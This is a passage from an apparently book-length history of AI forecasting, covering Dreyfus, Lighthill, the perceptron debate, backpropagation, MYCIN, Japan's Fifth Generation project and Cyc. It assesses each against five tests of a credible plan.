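Heuristics reduce *b* instead. If a rule of thumb picks out the five most promising moves at each step, searching ten moves ahead means examining only 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, lines of play, which takes ten seconds. But the rule will sometimes discard the best move. If it keeps that move 95% of the time, independently at each step, the chance that the best line survives all ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Dreyfus complained that every chess heuristic of the time either excluded some good moves or failed to prevent the combinatorial explosion.

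Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program shows the gap between a first success and the goal. In 1958 they wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give the problem-solving power their predictions required. Dreyfus reports that in October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

Chess is a favourable case because the rules determine every legal move. The executive with the sick-leave policy has no list of possible moves and cannot say in advance what would count as finished. Before GPS could search for a policy, somebody would have to define the states, the operators and the differences, which may be most of the work of solving the problem. The claim of 1957 therefore had two gaps. Search took too much computation on large formal problems, and nobody knew how to set up a search for the ill-structured problems that Simon had promised to solve.

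### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

In his 1965 paper for RAND, Dreyfus found the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Researchers had early success on simple tasks, predicted more, and then got stuck. He thought they got stuck because people have ways of handling information that the programs lacked. In one of Simon's transcripts, a chess player begins by noticing that an opposing rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves. Dreyfus argued that the layout of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to the rook, without a search through the pieces one by one, and that the programs imitated only the calculation that came afterwards.

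Dreyfus made a similar point about GPS. In one experiment, a person doing a logic exercise went back and corrected an earlier step. Newell and Simon admitted that nothing in GPS corresponded to this and suggested giving the program "a little continuous hindsight". He compared such repairs to the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to save their theory of the planets. In Lakatos's terms, Newell and Simon were revising the protective belt to save the core.

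Dreyfus also used evidence from machine translation, on which five American government agencies had spent about $16 million in ten years. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, concluded that the first researchers had solved many problems quickly because those were the easiest ones. His best-known example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", said of a child's toy box. A translator has to know that a box can fit in a playpen but not in a writing pen, which no dictionary or grammar supplies. Dreyfus later credited Bar-Hillel with the term "first-step fallacy", for the error of treating success on a simple version of a task as the first step towards the full one. Dreyfus compared this error to a man climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon.

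Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the first major collection of AI papers, answered this kind of criticism by arguing that intelligence forms a continuum, that their programs were at the low end of it, and that nobody had shown any barrier further along. This shifts the burden of proof, since people who claim to know a path ought to have some evidence that it continues. But the fallacy does not show that a path is blocked. The Wright brothers' first flight covered only 37 metres, and it really was a first step. A better test is how fast the computation a method needs grows as the problem gets bigger, and for heuristic search the growth was discouraging.

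Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which includes a chapter on Dreyfus's charges against Simon, headed "Liars?" Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a new chess program from MIT.

He was right about the method, since heuristic search over symbols that programmers had defined by hand never led to general intelligence. It failed mainly where he said it would, in language, perception and deciding what is relevant. Muehlhauser, who had expected to find the paper weak, judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons.

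Dreyfus was wrong about what computers could do. He classed chess as a game in which heuristic programs would run into fundamental limits, but programmers found a way around them. A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. With *b* possible moves at each turn, a program looking *d* turns ahead would have to examine about *b*ᵈ positions, and pruning at best reduces that number to about its square root. For twelve turns ahead in chess, that leaves around 2 billion positions. Deep Blue examined some 200 million a second, so it could get through them in about ten seconds.

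Dreyfus's larger mistake was to conclude that flexible, context-dependent tasks such as translation needed something other than a digital computer. He cited Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had suggested in 1961 that such tasks might call for a computer in which no single component has a simple, describable job. That describes an artificial neural network fairly well, but today's networks run on digital computers. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus often meant only digital computers programmed in the style of the 1960s. But Dreyfus wrote that machines for the flexible tasks "could not be digital computers", and that nothing could be done directly towards intelligent machines for the time being.

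Computer scientists at the time could hardly have known which half to believe. *AI prediction case study 2* concludes that they had many reasons to reject Dreyfus, an outsider to their field, but should at least have admitted that some of his analysis might be correct.

### The Lighthill report and McCarthy's answer

In Britain a sceptical outsider, the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, had more influence. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked him for an independent view of AI. He spent two months reading the literature and talking to researchers, and the council published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

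Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He saw respectable if disappointing progress in two of them, advanced automation and computer models of the brain and nervous system. He saw very little in the third, which was supposed to connect the other two. He called this part building robots, and it included general problem solving. Lighthill, a mathematician, singled out one cause, the "combinatorial explosion", or the growth of *b*ᵈ. Programs did well only when programmers put in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. The general-purpose program, he wrote, "seems as remote as ever". British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

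The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that the middle part was basic research with its own aim, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, made the same objection and added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had invented heuristics to reduce it. He was right about the history, but researchers' awareness of the problem did not show that they could overcome it.

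McCarthy conceded the main point about general methods. He wrote that every now and then somebody gets an idea for a scheme that can solve any problem once it has the relevant knowledge. He named GPS as an example and said that belief in it had led to published predictions, but that "regrettably they were mistaken". He still expected that one such scheme would eventually prove adequate, and he asked inventors to be more guarded in the meantime. McCarthy had bet David Levy, a Scottish chess master, £250 that a program would play better than an experienced amateur by 1978. Levy beat the best program that year and collected the money.

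Lighthill's forecasts were partly right. He reported a general view that nobody would build highly general learning systems in the twentieth century, and nobody did. He also thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

### The claim of 1957 by the five tests

Some of the goals Simon and Newell set could be checked, above all the chess title, but matching the whole range of the human mind could not. Their principle worked on small formal puzzles, but they had never shown it working on an ill-structured problem, the kind that mattered for their claim. The 1957 speech did not list what remained to be done. When Dreyfus looked for such a list, he found a December 1962 paper in which Newell, with a candour Dreyfus thought rare in the field, set out the problems of organising such programs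 and admitted that most were still unsolved. The performance forecasts all failed by their deadline. The only estimate of time was a round ten years, and there was no budget. In 1957 Simon and Newell had grounds to say that a computer could find proofs by a method resembling one that people use, but they had no evidence that the same method would work on a task such as drafting a sick-leave policy.

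## The perceptron, a method written off too early

While Simon and Newell were writing programs that searched through symbols, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was designing a machine that learned from examples. He worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo and called the machine a perceptron. By 1970 most AI researchers were confident that his approach was a dead end, but today's language models descend from it.

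### How a perceptron learns

In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) described a network with three kinds of unit. Sensory units respond to light and send signals to association units through randomly placed connections. Each association unit fires if the sum of its incoming signals reaches a threshold. These units drive response units, which stand for answers such as "square". Learning changes only how strongly each association unit influences the answer.

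Rosenblatt tried several learning rules, and the one that became standard corrects errors. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the sum exceeds its threshold. If it fires when it should not, the trainer lowers the weights of the active inputs. If it fails to fire when it should, the trainer raises them.

Suppose a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, has to learn AND, which means firing only when both inputs are 1. Its weights start at 2 and 0. The full rule also adjusts the threshold, which here stays fixed at 1.5. The trainer goes through the possible inputs in turn, and the unit makes three mistakes.

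| Inputs | Weights | Weighted sum | Mistake | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 | Fires | 1 and 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | Stays silent | 2 and 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 2 | Fires | 1 and 1 |

With both weights at 1, the sum exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are 1, so the unit has learned AND. Rosenblatt claimed that if any setting of the weights gives the right answers, the full rule will find one after a finite number of corrections, and this was later proved. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a history based partly on interviews with the researchers, quotes Marvin Minsky as saying that he did not believe the claim at first.

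For some tasks, though, no such setting exists. The simplest is exclusive or (XOR), in which the unit should fire only if exactly one input is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The unit must not fire when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, and therefore greater than *t*, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1, which it should not.

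Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. The inputs also connect directly to the output with weights of 1, so the output unit receives 1 when only one input is on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are. A threshold of 0.5 then gives XOR. But a person chose these weights, and Rosenblatt's rule corrects the output unit without showing which hidden units caused an error.

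A single unit can learn 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but not XOR. With four inputs, it can learn only 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3%. J. K. Hawkins used XOR as his example in a 1961 review of the field and warned that the share of learnable functions becomes vanishingly small as inputs are added.

### The claims of 1958

In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. The machine did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer. The simulation classified 100 squares by whether they were on the left or right of its field of view, 97 of them correctly. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". It also cited Rosenblatt as saying that instant translation of speech was only one more step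 away, though a difficult one.

The demonstration was weak evidence for any of this. The perceptron treated two images as similar if they covered much the same part of its field of view. As Olazaran points out, it could not have told squares from triangles if both had appeared at random on either side.

Rosenblatt (1962) blamed the newspapers, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had encouraged them. Rosenblatt (1958) had written in his laboratory's magazine, *Research Trends*, that the world was "about to witness the birth" of a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control".

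Rosenblatt's technical paper of the same year was much more sober. He wrote that the perceptron could learn to respond to definite objects but had great trouble with relations between them, for example when told to name the object left of the square. He compared it in this respect to patients with brain damage, and thought abstraction needed a system "more advanced in principle". Readers of the paper could see in 1958 that the perceptron as it stood would not lead to general intelligence.

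### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Minsky had gone to school with Rosenblatt and had worked on neural networks before giving them up. In the early 1960s, he and Seymour Papert decided to find out exactly what perceptrons could not do. They published part of their argument in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) and all of it in *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969).

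Their theorems concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights, in which each association unit receives input from only part of the picture. Some such restriction was needed because a unit connected to the whole picture could do the whole job by itself. One theorem shows that if each unit covers only a small patch, the machine cannot tell whether a figure is in one piece. For example, a long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a change at either end joins them, but changes at both ends leave two pieces again. To classify these figures correctly, each change alone must push the weighted sum over the threshold. No unit covers both ends, so when both change, the two increases add up and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece. This is the XOR problem again, with the ends of the figure as the two inputs.

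Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron can't tell whether the number of dark points in a picture is odd or even unless at least one of its units is connected to every point. For some tasks, the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture. They wrote that such machines do well on very simple problems but "deteriorate very rapidly" as the tasks get harder. Dreyfus had said much the same about the symbolic programs that Minsky preferred.

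Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem about learning in networks with more adjustable layers. Near the end of *Perceptrons*, they gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important problem and that somebody might still find a powerful learning theorem.

Many readers did not distinguish the proofs from the guess. According to Olazaran, they took the book to show that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, objected in a 1970 review that perceptron researchers had seen the single-layer machine as "a temporary handhold", whereas Minsky and Papert had treated it as the finished structure. He added that people are also bad at seeing whether a complicated figure is in one piece, as the two patterns on the book's cover demonstrated. Papert complained in 1988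 that AI researchers had used the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad".

O'Toole (2026), in *Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls Minsky and Papert's judgement the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology. It was a bad guess, but they had labelled it as a guess, and the readers who cited it as a proven result share the blame.

### How far the book caused the fall in funding

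Much of the field had collapsed before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow told Olazaran that his group at Stanford University "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training networks with two adjustable layers. Around 1965 he turned to adaptive filters, which use a similar learning rule and were later used in telephone modems. The neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money in 1966 and began work on the robot Shakey.

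Rosenblatt carried on, but with small grants. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that the office could give around $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. American science budgets had also grown more slowly from about 1965. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

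This makes the book the last push, as Olazaran puts it, and not the main cause. Minsky's influence is harder to rule out, because he had been making the same arguments at conferences since the late 1950s. Papert admitted that "some hostility" lay behind the work and that he and Minsky were partly motivated by seeing funds go to neural networks. He later retold the affair as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*, with himself and Minsky as huntsmen sent to kill one of two sister sciences so that the other, AI, could keep a rich lord's money. The AI community grew steadily during the 1970s, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM.

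In a later article, Olazaran argued that the "official" reading of the debate came from the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. That explains why so few people noticed the gap between the theorems and the guess. In his thesis, he made the stronger claim that nothing in the criticism was compelling in itself. This goes too far, because the theorems were correct, and Rosenblatt, Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute had all failed to find a dependable way to train more layers.

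### Backpropagation and AlexNet

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* that made a way to train networks with several layers widely known. Rosenblatt's units either fire or stay silent, so a slight change to a weight usually has no effect, and a trainer cannot tell whether the change was in the right direction. Rumelhart and his colleagues used units whose output rises smoothly with their input, so a slight change to any weight has a small, calculable effect on the final error.

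In the XOR example, the network's output might be too high when both inputs are 1. Raising one of the hidden unit's incoming weights by 0.01 might raise that unit's output by 0.002. If the final output falls by 0.5 for every increase of 1 in the hidden unit's output, it will fall by 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001, so the weight should go up. Backpropagation does this calculation for all the weights at once, working from the output back towards the inputs, and then adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

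The method lacks the guarantee that Rosenblatt had for a single layer, since it can get stuck at a poor setting, but it often worked well in practice. Small networks trained this way learned XOR, and larger ones soon recognized handwritten digits. Even so, many researchers in the 1990s and 2000s preferred other methods, which did as well or better on the small datasets then available.

Opinion shifted in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network called AlexNet in the annual ImageNet competition. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It had about 60 million weights, and its makers trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five or six days, using two graphics processors.

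### What anyone could have known in 1969

Researchers in 1969 knew from Hawkins's review that networks with hidden units could compute any logical function. Widrow had reported some success in training small ones by rules of thumb. A collection of reports edited by Rosenblatt (1963) includes a mathematical note by Harry Kesten on learning in "four-layer" perceptrons, so Rosenblatt's group was already studying networks that the book's theorems did not cover. The mathematics of backpropagation, the chain rule of calculus, was also available. Control engineers were using it in a similar way by the early 1960s, and in 1967 Shun'ichi Amari in Japan published a method of this kind for networks with hidden units.

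At the time, nobody knew whether larger networks could learn. A funder could reasonably refuse to buy Rosenblatt a bigger machine. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him at the Office of Naval Research, still thought decades later that a bigger machine would have been pointless because the electronics did not exist. Neglecting the training problem was much less reasonable, since a few mathematicians could have worked on it cheaply.

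Backpropagation alone would not have given Rosenblatt his talking machine. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The fastest computer of 1969, at about ten million operations a second, would have needed some 1,500 years to do them. AlexNet's training photographs came from the web, and people recruited over the internet labelled them. Rosenblatt had the right family of methods but no workable plan, because he lacked the training algorithm, the data and the compute, and had no way to tell how much data and compute he would need.

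Rosenblatt's claim did somewhat better on the five tests than Simon and Newell's. Recognising faces and translating speech are checkable goals, though building a machine like the human mind is not. He had demonstrated his principle only for a single adjustable layer. His modest forecasts succeeded. He calculated how often perceptrons of various sizes would tell a square from a circle, and reported that simulations had confirmed the theory's main predictions. His forecasts about speech and translation took more than half a century to come true. He had no usable estimate of cost or time, but in 1962 he did publish a list of fifteen open problems. It included how to train the earlier layers, but he put that among twelve he described as "mopping-up" operations.

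## Expert systems, the Fifth Generation project and Cyc

By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had given up on neural networks, and general problem solvers could still solve only puzzles. Lighthill had seen the programs' need for specialist knowledge as a weakness, but Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's who taught at Stanford, based his method on supplying that knowledge. His group's program Dendral worked out the structure of a molecule from the fragments it left in a mass spectrometer. Dendral used ordinary heuristic search, but most of its success came from rules that chemists had supplied about which bonds tend to break.

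Feigenbaum later generalised the lesson with Douglas Lenat. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued that a program must know a great deal about its world to do a complex task well, which they called the Knowledge Principle. They added that, to cope with surprises, a program must also be able to fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with its knowledge of distant fields. They expected a program's abilities to change in kind once it knew enough. If they were right, the way to general intelligence was mainly to write down what people know.

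### How an expert system reasons

An expert system stores knowledge as if-then rules and keeps them apart from the inference engine, a small general program that applies them. MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s, gave advice on antibiotics. Many of its rules carried a number for how strongly the conclusion follows. Here are three simplified rules in its style:

1. If the bacteria take up Gram's stain, are round and grow in chains, they are streptococci (0.7).
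2. If they are streptococci and the patient is newborn, they are group B streptococci (0.8).
3. If they are probably group B streptococci and the patient is not allergic to penicillin, give penicillin.

The engine starts from the question of which drug to give and works backwards. Rule 3 can answer it but requires the type of bacteria, so the engine tries rule 2. That rule requires the wider family, so the engine tries rule 1. Rule 1 depends on how the bacteria look under a microscope, which no rule can establish, so the engine prompts the doctor for it. If the answers fit the rules, the certainty that the bacteria are streptococci is 0.7, and the certainty for group B is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A doctor who doubts the advice can ask for the chain of rules behind it. To cover another disease, the programmers add rules without changing the engine.

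*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen by a physician who did not know how MYCIN worked. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, two younger doctors and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients actually received made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had made them or that one prescriber was a computer.

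The raters accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members, 62.5% for the best of them, and 30% for the student. MYCIN and three of the five faculty members covered every treatable infection. In one of its three worst results, MYCIN gave the kind of advice shown in the example above, prescribing penicillin for group B streptococci when most of the raters preferred a combination of two other drugs.

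The test used only ten cases, and MYCIN beat the best faculty member by just two ratings out of 80. Still, the test was fair by the standards of any decade, and it supports the claim that a few hundred rules can match specialists on a narrow task. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because people had examined the patients, decided which findings mattered and written them up before MYCIN began. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept such a program, and MYCIN never went into routine use.

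Expert systems became an industry in the 1980s, but their users soon found out how brittle they were. Specialist knowledge had turned out to be easier to write down than common sense. Lenat liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed measles when given a description of a rusty car, because nobody had entered a rule that cars do not catch diseases.

### Japan's ten-year plan

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up a research institute, ICOT, to develop a "fifth generation" of computers for what it called knowledge information processing. According to an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, reprinted in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), committees met well over a hundred times to settle the plan. They allowed three years for basic technologies, four for subsystems and three for a complete prototype,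 which was to have a thousand processors and make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. MITI spent about 8 billion yen on the initial stage, 22 billion on the intermediate stage and nearly 25 billion on the final stage, which it extended by a year. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million.

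The planners chose logic programming because they thought it would suit both reasoning and parallel computing. In Prolog, the language they began with, a programmer states facts, such as "Ann is Bob's parent" and "Bob is Cy's parent", and rules, such as "X is Z's grandparent if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z". If a user asks for Cy's grandparents, the computer looks for values of X and Y that satisfy the rule, and goes back to try others when a choice fails. Many of these choices are independent, so separate processors could in principle explore them at the same time.

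Prolog had no way to express such parallel work, which Furukawa called a serious problem. ICOT's researchers therefore designed another language, KL1. A KL1 program commits to one rule as soon as that rule's opening conditions hold, and drops the alternatives. This made the language suitable for a parallel machine but removed Prolog's automatic search for other answers. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, one of several reports that foreign researchers wrote in 1992, Warren judged KL1 too low-level for most users.

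ICOT met its hardware target. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes parallel inference machines with about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system to run them, and applications in legal reasoning, theorem proving and genetics. Warren credited ICOT with reaching more than 100 million inferences per second, some 2,500 times the 40,000 that the best Prolog systems had reached when Japan announced the project.

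By then ordinary computers had caught up. Furukawa reported that the speed of a single ICOT processor had quadrupled every three years, and commercial processors were improving at a similar rate. A special machine that takes three years to build must therefore be designed to run about four times as fast as current commercial processors just to match them when it is finished. Warren found that commercial processors already equalled or beat ICOT's workstations. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, gave the same explanation, although he still believed in specialised hardware. The project also suffered because ICOT's software ran properly only on ICOT's machines, which few people outside the project had.

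Shapiro (1992) had hoped that logic programming would prove its superiority beyond doubt within the project's ten years, but he concluded that ICOT's applications showed the approach to be practical without showing its "conclusive superiority". He thought this was partly because ICOT had developed them in an artificial setting, without people who needed them. Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) records that most foreign researchers praised the vision and named the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. Their praise should be discounted because many of them worked on logic programming themselves and wanted MITI to keep the institute open. Shapiro joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had lined up to lobby the officials. A blunter New York Times story of June 1992, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed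 many of its goals and that the computer industry did not want its technology.

Warren blamed the way MITI had organised the work, writing that "ten years of basic research cannot be tightly laid down in advance" with fixed phases, milestones and hardware deliverables. ICOT's overview describes a more flexible plan. The institute drew up the details of each stage only at the end of the previous one, and it changed course when it moved from Prolog to KL1. But it kept its commitment to special hardware, which held up less well over time than the rest of the project.

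A bigger difficulty follows from Feigenbaum's own principle that a program's power comes from the knowledge it contains. If so, inferences per second are the wrong thing to measure. Running MYCIN a thousand times faster would not have added to its knowledge of meningitis. Warren thought ICOT had put too much effort into hardware and operating systems and too little into knowledge. Yet Feigenbaum was the project's best-known champion in the West. In a 1983 book he predicted that the project would largely succeed and that the United States would fall behind without a similar effort.

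### Cyc and its staged plan

Fear of Japan led American companies to form a research consortium, MCC, in Austin, Texas. In 1984 Lenat joined it to build a stock of general knowledge, which he called Cyc.

Lenat's earlier programs had convinced him that AI needed a vast store of everyday knowledge. AM, the subject of his 1976 thesis, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 heuristics. It rediscovered the natural numbers and the primes, then stopped producing interesting results. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent heuristics, and it helped Lenat win a war-game tournament two years running, but eventually it stalled too. Lenat concluded that people keep going because they can draw analogies from the wide range of everyday things they know. WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994) quotes him as saying that around 1983 he saw almost every branch of AI "hitting the same brick wall" because programs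 lacked common sense.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, set out a plan, with dates, to translate a one-volume encyclopaedia by hand into frames, which are structured records that a program can reason with. The team would also enter whatever the writer of each article had assumed readers knew. For a three-sentence article on coke, the fuel, they recorded that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, that a fuel usually gets used up, and that factories mostly run a process because its products are worth more than its ingredients. Lenat (1995) later added other examples, including the fact that you have to be awake to eat, and argued that even children's books leave such things out.

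The team would begin with about 400 articles, each of a different type. Between 1988 and 1993, 10 to 50 assistants would add the other 30,000 or so by copying the most similar article and editing it, for instance turning the entry for pewter into one for Britannia metal. Most articles were a paragraph long, so at one paragraph per person per day the assistants' work would take about 150 person-years. Lenat and colleagues also predicted that the work would get easier. In 1985 an average article needed dozens of new common-sense frames, and they guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to about one for every ten articles.

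At that point they mentioned reading by machine only as one possible way to finish the encyclopaedia. By about 1990 Lenat had put it at the centre of the plan, which now had three stages:

1. People enter common sense by hand until Cyc knows enough to understand ordinary text.
2. Cyc learns mainly by reading and by talking to people.
3. When it has caught up with what people know, it runs experiments and makes discoveries.

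Lenat compared entering knowledge by hand to priming a pump. He expected Cyc to need less help adding facts as its knowledge grew, and eventually none.

### How the estimates turned out

Liu reports in *Cyc* that, after 40 years, the project had used 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years of work to produce 30 million rules. The table compares Lenat's main forecasts with what happened. An assertion is a single fact or rule in Cyc's memory.

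| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1985: the team will encode an encyclopaedia by about 1993, with some 150 person-years of data entry | By 1990 the team had turned from the articles themselves to the knowledge they take for granted; the whole project took about 2,000 person-years |
| 1991: Cyc will have about 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, and will then learn more easily by reading than from its staff | About 1 million assertions in 1994 and 24.5 million in 2017, with no sign that it could teach itself |
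| 2001: Cyc will have 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as a typical person | About 30 million in the 2020s |
| 2001: Cyc will know everything that humanity knows by 2011, and will then do experiments | Neither happened |

Cyc thus never reached the second stage, and the third never began. The 1991 forecast deserves the most weight because Lenat tied a new ability to the number of assertions. Cyc passed 10 million assertions some time before 2017 without gaining that ability. The test is imperfect because assertions vary in how much they express. One well-chosen general statement can replace hundreds of particular ones, and around 1990 the team rewrote Cyc's contents in a richer logical language.

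An example from 1985 shows why reading was so hard for Cyc. Lenat and colleagues wanted to enter an encyclopaedia's statement that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings, and they found six possible meanings. For example, the wings might be small compared with a metre rule, with the wings of other water birds, or with the rest of the grebe. The encyclopaedia meant that a grebe's wings are small for its body, by the standards of water birds. A person sees this at once and translates the sentence correctly. To do the same without help, Cyc would have needed much of the knowledge it was supposed to gain by reading. Lenat was betting that Cyc would be able to read once its knowledge base was large enough, but nobody could calculate how large that was, and he had no small-scale example of it happening.

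Cycorp, which Lenat formed in the 1990s to continue the work, found customers. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use and that Lenat considered it essentially done, apart from specialist knowledge. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among Cycorp's clients, who wanted help with tasks such as detecting insider trading and streamlining databases. Expert systems had done useful work of this kind since the 1980s, and it doesn't require a program that learns by itself.

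### The argument that Cyc never had enough money

Some defenders reply that nobody funded Cyc on the scale it needed. Its $200 million over 40 years comes to about $5 million a year, enough for around 50 people, while Japan spent twice that total on the Fifth Generation in 11 years. Cyc never came close to the 100 million assertions that Lenat associated with a typical person, so it remains possible that a finished Cyc would have learned to read.

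In 1985 Lenat and colleagues estimated that entering the encyclopaedia would take about 150 person-years, and the project eventually used 13 times as many. Anyone who replies that 2,000 person-years were too few has to accept that the estimate was wrong by far more than a factor of 13. This reply also overlooks Lenat's expectation that each addition would make the next one cheaper, so that the project would need less money and fewer staff over time. The cost of an assertion did fall, from roughly $5 before 2010 to less than $1 after 2015. But by then the staff were probably spending much of their time on customers' business rules, which somebody had already written down. A sevenfold saving after 30 years looks more like the result of ordinary practice than of a self-sustaining process.

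In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus defends Cyc more cautiously. He thinks that what Lenat attempted, getting machines to represent and reason about common sense, "still must be done", but he leaves the method open and does not expect Cyc to replace language models. Language models have since learned a good deal of everyday knowledge from text, without anyone entering it as logic. Lenat himself came to favour combining the two, and argued near the end of his life that a system like Cyc could make language models more trustworthy.

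Lenat had also known that he was taking a long shot. The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him as saying that anyone with a 2–10% chance of dramatically changing how the world works should take it. An attempt with those odds will probably fail, and its failure does not show that it was foolish. But Lenat did not attach such odds to the dates he gave the public.

### What would have counted against the plan

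In the 1985 paper, Lenat and colleagues took the unusual step of writing down what they would do if they missed each milestone. For example, if the team could not represent one article of every type after a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". The forecast about common-sense frames was even better, because anyone with access to the system could check it by counting how many new frames each article needed. A count that stayed in the dozens would have suggested that common sense has no manageable core. Even for that case, the paper lists remedies, such as better tools or simulations of the world, but no point at which the team would stop. Once the team stopped working through the encyclopaedia, the count no longer measured its progress.

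Lenat and colleagues also wrote that if connecting Cyc to other programs did not improve those programs, the project might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve", and might have to wait until Cyc was nearly its final size. They did not say how large Cyc would be at the knee, so almost any failure could be explained by saying that Cyc needed more knowledge. The argument about funding works the same way. A claim that a method will succeed above some unknown scale may be true, but no result below that scale can refute it.

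Lakatos would have let Lenat persist with Cyc only if he kept an honest public record. For most of Cyc's history, outsiders could not check that record. Cycorp released part of the system in 2001 but withdrew it in 2017, and never ran Cyc on the public tests that other AI researchers used. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", but adds that he never managed to use it.

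The team could have run a fair, inexpensive test by giving Cyc a fresh set of newspaper articles each year and measuring how many sentences it translated correctly without help. Lenat would have had to predict the score beforehand, at 5 million assertions, 10 million and so on. Steadily rising scores would have been a strong argument for more funding, and flat scores would have been a reason to stop.

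### The two plans by the five tests

MYCIN does well on the tests because its goal was narrow and its builders had a working principle. The Fifth Generation project and Cyc were more ambitious and failed in different ways.

| Test | Fifth Generation | Cyc |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable goal | Yes for inferences per second, no for "knowledge information processing" | Yes for learning by reading, but Cycorp published no regular measure of it |
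| A principle shown to work | Parallel logic programs ran, but nobody had shown that faster inference produces intelligence | Reasoning from hand-entered facts worked; learning to read by having enough of them did not, even on a small scale |
| A list of what remains | Detailed for the machine, thin for the knowledge | Detailed in 1985, but without the size at which reading would begin |
| Performance forecasts that come true | Yes for the hardware | No, from the 1990s onwards |
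| A usable estimate of cost and time | Finished a year late, on a budget that MITI set year by year | Too low by a factor of more than ten, with the main goal still unmet |

Japan's planners nearly met their schedule because their goal was to build a computer, which engineers knew how to do. Lenat tried to schedule when a program would begin to learn for itself, which he had never seen happen.

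## OpenAI's plans of 2015 and 2016 and how GPT came about

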